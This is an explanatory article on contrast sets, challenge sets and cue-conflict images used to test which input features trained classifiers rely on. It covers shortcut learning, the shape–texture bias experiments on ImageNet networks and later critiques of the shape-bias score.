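# Contrast sets, challenge sets and cue-conflict stimuli: testing what a trained system relies on

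## Why a test must make the shortcut and the intended label disagree

Contrast sets, challenge sets and cue-conflict stimuli are test inputs for finding out which properties of an input a trained machine-learning system uses. An ordinary test measures only how often the system's answer is right, and a system can be right nearly every time by using a property its designers never meant it to use. Image recognition and language processing each have their own versions, and linguists used a related method centuries earlier. All these tests need inputs on which two properties call for different answers, because only then does the system's answer help show which property it uses.

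### What an ordinary test measures

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. The correct category for an input is its label: "gull" for a photograph, say, or "positive" for a film review. Nobody writes the sorting rule by hand. Developers collect examples with their correct labels, and an algorithm adjusts the numerical parameters of a model until the model's outputs fit those labels. Ordinary training, which papers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average error on the training data:

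(1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is one of N training inputs, yᵢ is its label, f_θ(xᵢ) is the model's output, and the loss ℓ measures how far the output is from the label. The formula has no term for which part of the input led to the output. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that ordinary training will therefore favour some other attribute if it correlates with the label and is easier to learn.

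To check a model, developers usually split their examples at random before training and hold one part back as a test set. The random split gives both parts the same make-up (such a test set is called "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed), so a good score shows that the model has done more than memorise. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the score as a guarantee about average performance on future data from the same source. The score does not show which rule the model used.

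In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The network scored well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters broke the link between position and shape. It had learned position, and nothing in the training data indicated that shape was the intended rule.

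Shape here is the intended feature, the property of the input that the designers want the answer to depend on. Position is a shortcut, another property that predicted the answer in training and that a system can use instead. Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" for the decision rule and "shortcut feature" for the property. They also describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans partly by recognising the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and did much worse on scans from new hospitals. They repeat an anecdote, from a personal communication, about rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for odour.

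### An example with numbers

Suppose a developer wants to tell gulls from woodpeckers and has a test set of 1,000 photographs, 500 of each bird, from the same source as the training data. Gulls usually appear on beaches and woodpeckers in forests. The bird has its usual background in 950 of the photographs but not in the other 50. A bird rule classifies each photograph by the bird and is always right. A background rule outputs "gull" for any beach and "woodpecker" for any forest.

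| | Beach | Forest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Gull** | 475 pictures. Both rules: "gull" | 25 pictures. Bird rule: "gull". Background rule: "woodpecker" |
| **Woodpecker** | 25 pictures. Bird rule: "woodpecker". Background rule: "gull" | 475 pictures. Both rules: "woodpecker" |

The background rule scores 95% on the whole test set and 0% on the 50 mismatched pictures. The other 950 pictures contribute nothing to telling the rules apart, because both rules give the same output on every one of them. (Waterbirds, a standard benchmark of birds pasted onto land and water scenes, has the same layout.)

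The ordinary test separates a perfect bird rule from the shortcut, 100% against 95%, but a developer has only a classifier that scores 95% for unknown reasons. A classifier that looks only at the bird, and misidentifies one in twenty whatever the scenery, also scores 95%, and should score about the same on the mismatched pictures. Higher scores can mislead as well. A classifier that gets all 950 matched pictures right and 20 of the 50 mismatched ones scores 97% overall, but only 40% on the mismatched ones.

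If all 1,000 pictures had the usual background, the mismatched cells would be empty and the two rules would score exactly the same. D'Amour and colleagues call this situation underspecification, where many different predictors do equally well on matching data and training returns one of them more or less arbitrarily. They found that even training runs identical except for the random seed can produce models with different shortcuts. In other cases, the shortcut predicts the label better than the intended feature does. They cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The surgeons may have known things that the image does not show, so a model that uses the ink can score higher on matching data than any model that uses only the skin, and choosing the model with the highest score would then select the shortcut.

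Fifty pictures are also too few for a precise estimate, since a score of 40% on them has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The tester therefore has to fill the mismatched cells on purpose, and the mix of pictures affects the score. With equal numbers in all four cells, a classifier that follows the background rule scores 50%, which is chance. With only mismatched pictures, it scores 0%. *Spawrious* (2023), an image benchmark, uses only mismatched pictures by reversing the pairing of background and label between training and test. The same rule produces both scores, but a reader who does not know the mix could easily conclude that a classifier scoring 50% has learned nothing and that one scoring 0% has learned the labels backwards.

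A test like this can distinguish two rules only if they give different labels for some of its pictures. Moving the stars and moons shows whether a model relies on position, but shape and pixel-counting still give the same label for every picture until the sizes vary too. For this reason, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, say that such tests have only negative predictive power, meaning that failure shows a model has the wrong rule but success does not show it has the right one. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) adds that a high score on shifted data may be an accident.

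### Which correlations are spurious

The link between beaches and gulls is a spurious correlation, a term with more than one meaning. In statistics it means a correlation without causation, due to coincidence or a common cause. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that such a correlation can still be useful. The tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so each reliably predicts the other, though changing the tide would not brighten the sky. Very few of the machine-learning papers Bell and Wang reviewed relied on a formal causal definition. Researchers mostly called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, differed from what a human would use, or did harm.

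*UNMASK* (2026), a study of text classifiers, uses a purely statistical definition, in which a label y and an attribute a are spuriously correlated when P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y) in the training data. In the bird example, the probability of "gull" is 0.5 overall and 0.95 given a beach, so the beach meets this definition. But the probability of "gull" given a gull-shaped bird is 1, so taken literally, the definition also covers the intended feature.

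*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) considers the sentence "the pizza was amazing" in reviews by people who like pizza, where both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with a positive label. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the label unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" flips it. This difference appears only when someone changes the words, and knowing what the new label should be requires some knowledge of the task. *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) similarly calls a correlation spurious if changing the property would not affect whether the label applies: "the beach is not what makes a seagull a seagull". This sense of "spurious" is the most useful for a tester because it identifies what to edit. It also requires a person to decide what the intended feature is, since that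 can't be determined from the data.

A model may or may not rely on a spurious correlation in its training data. *UNMASK* distinguishes the correlations that exist in a dataset from the subset that a given model uses, and finding that subset requires testing the model.

### The main designs and an older one

Starting from a gull on a beach, a test designer can reach a mismatched cell by changing only the scene, which keeps the correct label the same, or only the bird, which changes the label. The main designs differ in which one they change and in whether they edit an existing example or make a new one.

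A cue is any property of the input that carries evidence about the label. A cue-conflict image combines two cues that point to different labels, such as the outline of a cat and the skin texture of an elephant. A background swap places an object in scenery that usually accompanies a different label. Challenge sets and contrast sets serve a related purpose, mostly for language. A challenge set collects examples, usually new ones, that target a single phenomenon or suspected shortcut. A contrast set is a handful of close variants of one existing test example, edited so that the correct label usually changes. In counterfactual revision, a person rewrites a text just enough to make a different label correct.

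The linguist's minimal pair is a precursor of these designs. It is a pair of words that differ in one sound and in meaning, like "pat" and "bat", and it shows that the language treats the two sounds as distinct. Kibort, in *Tracking the origins of the concept 'feature'*, finds the method in the First Grammatical Treatise, whose anonymous Icelandic author used such pairs in the mid-twelfth century to work out which sounds needed their own letters. The Swiss phonetician Jost Winteler used a similar substitution test in 1876.

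A year later the English phonetician Henry Sweet faced the same problem as in the example of the stars and moons. Dresher's *Contrast in Phonology 1867–1967* describes how he analysed "bait" and "bet". The vowel of "bait" is longer and tenser, and it ends in a glide towards "ee". These three properties go together in English, so the pair proves that the vowels contrast but doesn't show which property distinguishes them. Sweet chose the glide after considering the properties separately. For example, a speaker can lengthen the vowel of "bit" without turning it into "beat". One pair is weak evidence in any case, and *The Commutation Test and Minimal Pairs* advises phonologists to test several series of words, until further series add little.

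Researchers later applied the method to language models, programs that assign probabilities to strings of words. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) credits Linzen and colleagues (2016) with pioneering this. The tester presents two sentences such as "The man drinks coffee everyday" and "The man drink coffee everyday", an example from *Controlled Evaluation of Grammatical Knowledge in Mandarin Chinese Language Models* (2021), and counts the model correct if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability. The test uses pairs because, as *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (2018) explains, the probabilities of two nearly identical sentences are directly comparable, while the probability of a single sentence does not measure its acceptability without some normalisation. Gardner and colleagues present their contrast sets as a continuation of this tradition, expanding each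 pair to a set.

### What a test can ask

Such tests can measure which cue a classifier prefers when two conflict, how much it relies on a cue, and what it represents internally, and the three results need not agree. Preference can be measured by showing the classifier gulls in forests and counting how often its output matches the bird and how often it matches the background. Reliance on the background is the drop in accuracy when the background is blanked out or when birds and backgrounds are paired at random. To test what the classifier represents, a simple readout is trained to recover the bird's species from its internal activity. If that works, the species is decodable, whether or not the classifier uses it. For example, a classifier that follows the background whenever there is one, but names birds correctly against a blank screen, would always prefer the background in a conflict and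 yet lose no accuracy when the background is blanked out.

The same ambiguity arises for an agent, a system that takes actions. Reinforcement learning adjusts how the agent chooses actions so that it earns more reward. If two goals call for the same actions throughout training, they earn the same reward. This happens with "reach the coin" and "go right" in the video game CoinRun when the coin always lies at the right-hand end. The agent may have learned either goal, and only a situation in which the two call for different actions can show which. Shortcuts can also affect an agent's intermediate choices, such as whether to search the web. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language-model agent on factual questions, for which web search helps, and on mathematics problems, for which it does not. In one run, every factual question carried a tag that looked like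 a web-index entry. Later adding that tag to problems from the same mathematics collection raised the share of unneeded searches from 2.7% to 22.6%. Accuracy was 54.0% without the tag and 53.4% with it, so a test that scored only the final answers would have missed the change.

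## Shape–texture conflict images: construction and results

The best-known cue-conflict images combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, showed such images to people and to four convolutional neural networks, then the standard type of image classifier. The networks had been trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. People nearly always classified the images by shape, while all four networks classified them more often by texture than by shape.

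### Why silhouettes and drawings had not settled the matter

This result surprised many researchers, who thought that these networks assembled edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Some evidence supported this view. *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) tested three networks on drawings of 61 everyday objects. The networks named about 80–90% of the colour versions correctly. Accuracy fell by about 15% in greyscale and by a further 30% for silhouettes but remained far above chance, and Kubilius and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned abstract representations of shape. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) found that networks trained on ImageNet tended to group objects by shape rather than colour, although the strength of this tendency varied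 greatly between networks that differed only in their random seed.

Other findings suggested that networks rely on texture. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, scrambled photographs, keeping their local textures but destroying their overall arrangement. People found the scrambled images much harder to recognise, but the accuracy of the network VGG-16 fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%.

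Geirhos and colleagues began with images that contained no conflict. On silhouettes, their four networks scored between 44% and 54%, and people scored 75%. On edge drawings, the networks scored between 18% and 40%, and people scored 87%. The networks may have scored lower because they make little use of shape, or because networks often do badly on images whose general appearance is new to them, whatever cue they use. A network trained on photographs has seen few if any silhouettes or line drawings.

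Even high scores on silhouettes would not have shown which cue a network relies on, because a network that recognises silhouettes might still use texture when both cues are present. A score of 50% is well above chance, which is about 6% with 16 possible answers, but it is compatible with reliance on either shape or texture. The experimenters therefore needed cue-conflict images that looked reasonably like photographs.

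### Making the conflict images

The experimenters collected 160 photographs of single objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, bottle and car. They also collected 48 texture images, three per category. For animals, a texture image was typically a patch of skin or fur that filled the frame. A bottle has no comparable surface, so its texture image showed many bottles side by side. This fits the experimenters' definition of texture as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout. They defined shape as all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside its outline.

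They combined the two kinds of picture by style transfer, a technique that Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, had introduced for rendering photographs in the manner of famous paintings. The technique uses a network that has already learned to recognise objects. Let F_ik be the response of filter i at position k in some layer of that network. The responses in a higher layer serve as a description of the picture's content, because they record which patterns occur and roughly where. The style is described by how strongly each pair of filters responds together:

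G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk

Because the sum runs over all positions, G records which patterns occur together but not where. For a photograph of elephant skin, G reflects the wrinkles and the grey, and it would change little if someone cut up the photograph and rearranged the pieces.

The algorithm then starts from an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to reduce a total error:

L = α L_content + β L_style

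L_content is the squared difference between the new image's filter responses and those of the object photograph. L_style is the squared difference between the new image's G and that of the texture image, added up over several layers. The weights α and β determine how much each source matters. Gatys and colleagues point out that usually no image satisfies both demands perfectly, so the result is a compromise, and one source can come through more clearly than the other. (This is among the later objections to these images, which Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, set out in detail.)

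Geirhos and colleagues made five images for each of the 16 × 16 combinations of shape category and texture category, for a total of 1,280. Pairing every object with every texture would have given 160 × 48 = 7,680 images, too many for one person to view in a session. In 80 of the 1,280 images, the shape and texture categories are the same, such as a bicycle shape with a bicycle texture. Geirhos and colleagues excluded these from the analysis because they contain no conflict, leaving 1,200 images.

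The experimenters used only source images that all four networks classified correctly, replacing any that failed. If a network can't recognise a certain patch of elephant skin, then its output of "cat" for a cat covered in that skin doesn't show whether it relies more on shape than on texture, because the texture was never evidence for "elephant". The selection ensures that each cue was sufficient before blending, but not that both cues survive it. The experimenters acknowledge that a substantial fraction of the finished images seemed hard to recognise for both people and networks.

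In one of the paper's examples, the network ResNet-50 assigned 81.4% probability to "Indian elephant" when given a patch of elephant skin, and 71.1% to "tabby cat" when given an ordinary photograph of a cat. For an image with the cat's shape and the elephant's skin, its top three outputs were "Indian elephant" at 63.9%, "indri" (a kind of lemur) at 26.4% and "black swan" at 9.6%. None of these is a kind of cat, and the skin alone had produced the same top three categories in the same order.

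### Testing people and networks on the same images

The human participants sat in a dark cabin with their heads on a chin rest. In each trial they saw a fixation square for 300 milliseconds, then the image for 200 milliseconds, then a screen of visual noise for another 200. They had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The experimenters used the noise as a mask to limit the brain's processing of the image after it disappeared. They wanted to make the comparison with the networks as fair as possible, because the networks process an image in a single forward pass.

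Participants were told to click on the category they saw, to guess if unsure, and that there was no right answer. The instructions did not mention shape or texture. Across nine experiments, 97 people completed 48,560 trials, but most of those experiments were controls or tests without conflict. The main result for humans comes from ten people who each saw all 1,280 conflict images in a session of about 47 minutes.

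The networks received the same images. They had learned 1,000 fine-grained ImageNet categories, so the experimenters mapped their outputs onto the 16 broad ones. For example, "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

The score, called shape bias, is the share of shape answers among the answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a network classifies the 1,200 conflict images, and its output matches the shape for 180 of them, the texture for 420 and neither for the remaining 600. Shape bias excludes the 600 answers that match neither cue, so it is 180 / (180 + 420) = 30%, even though the output matches the shape on only 15% of the images. A second network with 360 shape answers, 840 texture answers and no others also has a shape bias of 30%.

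Such answers are common in practice. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran a ResNet-50 of their own on the same images. Its output matched the shape on 11.7% of them and the texture on 48.4%, which gives a shape bias of 19.5% and leaves about 40% of the images uncounted. The score therefore describes preference among the answers that fit either cue, and it has to be read that way in the results of Geirhos and colleagues:

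| | Shape answers | Texture answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **People** | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| **AlexNet** | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| **GoogLeNet** | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| **ResNet-50** | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| **VGG-16** | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The gap between people and networks is very large. The networks also differ considerably from one another, and AlexNet, the oldest, is fairly close to an even split between shape and texture. The paper reports a similar preference for texture in a much deeper network, a wider one and a very compact one, and in one trained on a different photograph collection, Open Images.

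The human preference for shape did not depend on the neutral wording of the instructions. When the experimenters told another ten people to answer by shape, the results hardly changed. Ten others were told to ignore the shape and click on the texture, but they still gave a substantial share of shape answers. People had scored 90% on the texture images shown alone, so they could usually recognise the textures when there was no conflicting shape.

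The strength of the networks' preference for texture depends on how the images are made. As a control, Geirhos and colleagues used silhouettes as masks to cut out textures, and the networks' preference for texture was weaker on these images. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, independently tested a network called VGG-19 on 40 images of the same kind. The network's first choice matched the shape for five images, the texture for four and neither for the other 31. Of the two relevant labels, the network gave the texture label the higher probability for 23 images and the shape label for 17. The shape label had the higher probability for 14 of the 20 man-made objects but only 3 of the 20 animals.

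Baker and colleagues also distinguished two kinds of shape information, an object's overall form and its local contours. When they disrupted the overall form but preserved the local contours, human accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When they altered the local contours and left the overall form intact, people had no difficulty and the networks failed. They concluded that the networks used short stretches of edge and had no access to overall form. So a network that scores low on shape bias may still use some contour information.

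These results are for networks designed between 2012 and 2015, and some later models score very differently. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) measured a shape bias of 60% for a large model trained on images with captions, and cited a score of 99% for Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier. They also found that blurring the test images raised the first model's score, because blurring removes fine texture.

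### Changing the training data

Networks trained on photographs may go by texture because, as Brendel and Bethge had shown, texture is nearly enough for the task. They built BagNets, which are ResNet-50s altered so that they can only analyse small square patches of an image. A BagNet computes the evidence for each category in every patch separately and averages the results. The positions of the patches have no effect, so a picture of five loose wheels would give it more evidence for "bicycle" than a picture of a bicycle. With patches of 17 × 17 pixels, in images of 224 × 224, a BagNet was as accurate on ImageNet as AlexNet. Some of what it had learned was plainly a shortcut. It often identified the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because people who catch a tench tend to be photographed holding it.

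If small patches are enough to get most of the labels right, ordinary training does little to make a network combine them into a shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested this explanation by making a version of ImageNet in which texture no longer predicted the label. They redrew every photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434 and kept the original label. In the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, a picture of a lemur or a teapot might have the brushwork of any painting in the collection, but its large outlines mostly survive.

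The optimisation method they had used for the test images was far too slow for a collection of this size. They used a faster method from Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*. If x is the photograph's responses for one filter and y is the painting's, the method rescales x so that it has the mean μ and standard deviation σ of y:

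AdaIN(x, y) = σ(y) · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(y)

A second network turns the rescaled responses back into an image. Using different techniques to make the training and test images also prevented a network from raising its score on the conflict images just by adapting to quirks of the method that produced them.

After training on Stylized-ImageNet, the shape bias of ResNet-50 rose from 22% to 81%. AlexNet and VGG-16 changed in a similar way.

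This result would be harder to interpret if the stylised images still contained local clues to the label, so the BagNets served as a check for such clues. The table gives top-5 accuracy, which counts an output as correct if the right category is among the network's five most probable. Each network was tested on the same kind of images it was trained on.

| Network | Patch size | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
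| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **ResNet-50** | No limit | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| **BagNet-33** | 33 × 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| **BagNet-17** | 17 × 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| **BagNet-9** | 9 × 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |

Limiting a network to the smallest patches lowers its accuracy by 23 percentage points on ordinary photographs and by 69 on stylised ones. Stylisation had therefore removed most of the local information, so a network had to combine distant parts of the image to do well. Some local information remained, since BagNet-33 still reached 48.9%, and a patch of that size can contain a piece of contour as well as texture. The BagNet results show what a network needs to succeed on the stylised dataset. The evidence that ResNet-50 itself had switched cues comes from the conflict images.

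The networks also transferred unequally between the two datasets. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 16.4% on stylised images, while one trained on stylised images scored 82.6% on ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues interpret the second figure as evidence that shape-based features generalise well. According to their appendix, however, they started the stylised training from a network already trained on ImageNet, so part of the 82.6% may come from that earlier training.

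The paper also claims that a higher shape bias improves accuracy and robustness, but its results are mixed. In one set of tests, the network trained only on stylised images was more accurate than the original under most distortions, such as added noise and reduced contrast. But on a standard benchmark of 15 kinds of image corruption, its error was slightly higher than the original's (77.3 against 76.7), and it was no better at locating objects. The clear gains on the corruption benchmark and in locating objects came from networks trained on both stylised and ordinary images. Since stylised training changes much more than the choice between shape and texture, these gains can't be credited to shape bias alone.

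The evidence that training data can change which cue a network relies on is stronger. ResNet-50's preference reversed after training on stylised images, with no change in architecture. Hermann and colleagues reached the same conclusion without stylised images. They first tested whether shape was harder for networks to learn, using large letters built from small copies of another letter. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. They then trained ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet photographs and varied how they prepared them. Switching from the usual random crops, which often cut off part of the object's outline, to central crops raised shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Larger random crops combined with colour distortion, blur, noise and longer training raised it to 62.2%. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%, as one would expect if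 texture is useful for labelling those photographs.

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) produced an even larger shift in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*. They adjusted the sharpness, contrast and colour of the training images over time to imitate how human sight develops from birth to age 25. On a collection of 1.5 million photographs, the shape bias of ResNet-50 rose from 34% to 90%, and a milder version of the schedule reached 70% with slightly better accuracy than ordinary training. Shape bias was markedly lower in a control experiment that shuffled the same adjustments in time, so the order of training images can also affect which cue a network relies on.

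## What the shape-bias score measures

Researchers disagree about whether ResNet-50's shape-bias score of 22% reflects the network or the images, partly because they treat three measurements as one. The score measures the network's preference between cues. This can differ from its reliance on a cue, which is how much accuracy it loses when the cue is removed. Both can differ from its sensitivity to a cue, which is how well it can identify the category from that cue, for instance when the image contains nothing else.

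Suppose a network can recognise every object equally well from its shape alone or its texture alone. It is fully sensitive to both cues. Removing either one doesn't reduce its accuracy, because the other remains, so its reliance on each is zero. But it can give only one answer for a conflict image, and if texture always had a slight advantage, its shape bias would be 0%.

### How strongly each cue appears in the image

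The conflict images may contain more texture than shape. Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole frame, including the background, while the object fills only part of it. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, tested whether this affects the score. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and the conflict images of Geirhos and colleagues, and changed only the images. First they made everything outside the object white, and then they shrank the object. They report the shape bias and the share of images for which the answer matched either cue, and multiplying the two gives the other columns here:

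| Test images | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Original** | 21.4% | 14.1% | 51.7% | 34.2% |
| **White background** | 66.3% | 44.0% | 22.3% | 33.7% |
| **White background, half size** | 87.7% | 50.1% | 7.0% | 42.9% |
| **White background, quarter size** | 89.1% | 38.0% | 4.7% | 57.3% |

The same network therefore counts as strongly texture-biased or strongly shape-biased depending on the test images. Wolff and Wolff expected shrinking the object to favour shape because its textured area falls with the square of its size, while the length of its contours falls only in proportion to its size.

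A white background removes texture, but it also makes the outline stand out more. When Wolff and Wolff put a landscape behind the object instead, the shape bias was 55.2%, still far above the original score but below the 66.3% for white. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, faded the background texture from full strength to plain white. At each setting, they used 33,600 triplets to compare each conflict image with one that shared its shape and one that shared its texture. Shape bias rose in every model they tested as the background faded.

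Wolff and Wolff also trained networks from scratch on artificial images, where they could control each cue. The images used three shapes, three textures and four colours, and each category combined two of these features, such as a plus sign and a blue circle. After training, they showed the networks pairs of features from different categories and counted how often each feature determined the answer. The features that covered the most pixels did so most often. When they swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, this pattern of preferences reversed. With size controlled, they found no general preference for shape, texture or colour.

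A cue's strength depends on more than its size. Preference for the blue circle fell when its hue varied more between images, when its colour was closer to the green circle's, and when it was missing from some images of its category. In another experiment, each training picture of a handwritten digit also contained a single pixel whose position indicated the label. A network trained on these pictures could barely classify the digits once the pixel was removed, although a digit covers far more of the image. The pixel was always the same for a given label, while people write digits in many ways. When Wolff and Wolff trained a network only on digits close to the average for their label, it learned the digits instead of the pixel.

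These experiments show that cue strength can reverse a preference, but not that the preference for texture on ImageNet comes entirely from the test images. Geirhos and colleagues used cut-out textures as a control, which also had white around them, and the networks still preferred texture. Wolff and Wolff reply that a filled silhouette removes the contours inside the object, which style transfer partly preserves. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Baker, Cutler and colleagues similarly note that many tests use only an object's outer contour, although inner contours, shading and shadows also convey its shape.

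A rendered object retains these inner cues and needs no style transfer. In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) used a 3D simulator to cover models of everyday objects, such as a teapot and a lemon, with seven animal skins, such as elephant and zebra. They rendered the 56 combinations from many angles and gave the images to a ResNet-18. On images that the network had classified correctly with the original surface, each skin reduced accuracy by 90–95%. The network's answers also matched the skin more often than the object. This second result is the evidence that the network prefers texture to shape, because mere confusion at the strange combinations would also reduce accuracy.

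The pitcher was an exception: the network most often labelled it "vase", whatever skin it was given. Leclerc and colleagues suggest that vases in the training photographs have such varied surfaces that the network had to learn their shape, which fits the finding about variable cues. Their experiment shows that a preference for texture can appear without style transfer or a textured background, but it doesn't measure that preference in general, because animal skins are unusually informative textures. Kim and colleagues point out that the metal surface of a car or a boat is little help in identifying the object.

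### What a network loses without a cue

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that conflict images are the wrong way to find out what a network depends on. A cue may determine the network's answer on a conflict image because it is conspicuous, even if the network could classify ordinary photographs without it. They therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy fell.

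The experimenters used 800 photographs, 50 for each of 16 everyday categories, in five conditions. One condition left the photographs unchanged. To disrupt global shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up the contours of an object's parts. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but mostly spares strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph, for 200 milliseconds. The table gives accuracy as a share of what the same people or network achieved on the unchanged photographs.

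| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **People** | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| **ResNet-50, standard training** | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| **ResNet-50, modern training** | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| **CLIP** | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was weakened but only 28% when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. The modern ResNet-50 has the same architecture but was trained for longer, with more varied distortions of the training images, and it kept more than twice as much accuracy when local shape was disrupted. CLIP, which learned from photographs paired with captions, came close to people in every column.

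What a model relies on also depends on the task. When Burgert and colleagues tested all 1,000 ImageNet categories separately, weakening texture reduced accuracy to an average of 62% of its original level. Disrupting local shape reduced accuracy more in 88% of the categories, with exceptions including zebras and stone walls. ResNet-50s trained on aerial photographs relied much more on texture, unsurprisingly given that their categories include fields and residential areas. Those trained on medical images often relied on colour.

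The comparison between 80% and 28% has a weakness because the experimenters did not reduce the two cues equally. They checked their image changes with measures of texture (fine local variation) and shape (edge structure). At almost the same setting as in the main experiment, the filter left 52% of the texture measure, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape measure. A network that relied equally on both cues could therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffle. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods reduce cues without eliminating them.

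Shuffling also adds straight edges between the pieces. As a control, the experimenters drew the edges from a shuffled image onto the intact photograph. With an 8 × 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 54% on these photographs and 7% on the shuffled ones. The grid lines alone lower the score considerably, though moving the pieces clearly lowers it further. ConvNeXtV2, a more recent network, scored 91% and 35%, so its loss is easier to attribute to the disrupted shape.

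Burgert and colleagues also criticize the original human experiment because the icons participants clicked on were silhouettes. Someone unsure whether to call an image a cat or an elephant could compare it with a picture of each shape, but not of either texture. They replaced the icons with an alphabetical grid of category names and added a "not clear" button. But they showed no conflict images, so we can't tell from their results how much the icons contributed to the original participants' 95.9% shape bias. The earlier control, in which people were told to answer by texture, doesn't settle this either if those participants clicked on the same icons.

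### What the ratio leaves out

The score ignores answers that match neither cue, so very different models can have the same score. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a model that matches the shape in 8% of the images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as a model that matches the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%.

The score can also rise while shape recognition gets worse. When Wolff and Wolff shrank the objects from half to quarter size in the last step of their experiment, shape bias rose from 87.7% to 89.1%, but the share of shape answers fell from 50.1% to 38.0%. The score rose only because texture answers fell by a larger proportion. Kim and colleagues found something similar when they quantised networks (stored their numbers less precisely to save memory). Stronger quantisation raised shape bias on the original conflict images even as the networks became less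 accurate on ordinary photographs.

The score also depends on which answers are permitted. A network trained on ImageNet chooses among 1,000 categories, but the conflict test uses far fewer. Suppose the image has the shape of a cat and the network's top three answers are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog". If "rabbit" is not among the test's categories, the network's answer becomes "cat", which counts as recognising the shape. Kim and colleagues compared the two ways of scoring for a large group of convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. With restricted answers, average accuracy was 20% for shape and 30% for texture. With all 1,000 categories, it was 4% and 21%. Dividing the shape average by the sum of the two averages gives a shape bias of 40% with restricted answers and 16% with all categories, for the same networks and images.

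People also have trouble with some of these images. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in each conflict image. They named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. Agreement between them (Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. People had scored 90% when Geirhos and colleagues showed them the texture images alone, so blending probably made many textures hard to recognise. This suggests that the human preference for shape partly reflects weak texture cues. Texture was the easier cue for the networks, so the same image can present a strong shape to a person and a weak one to a network, which complicates any direct comparison of their scores.

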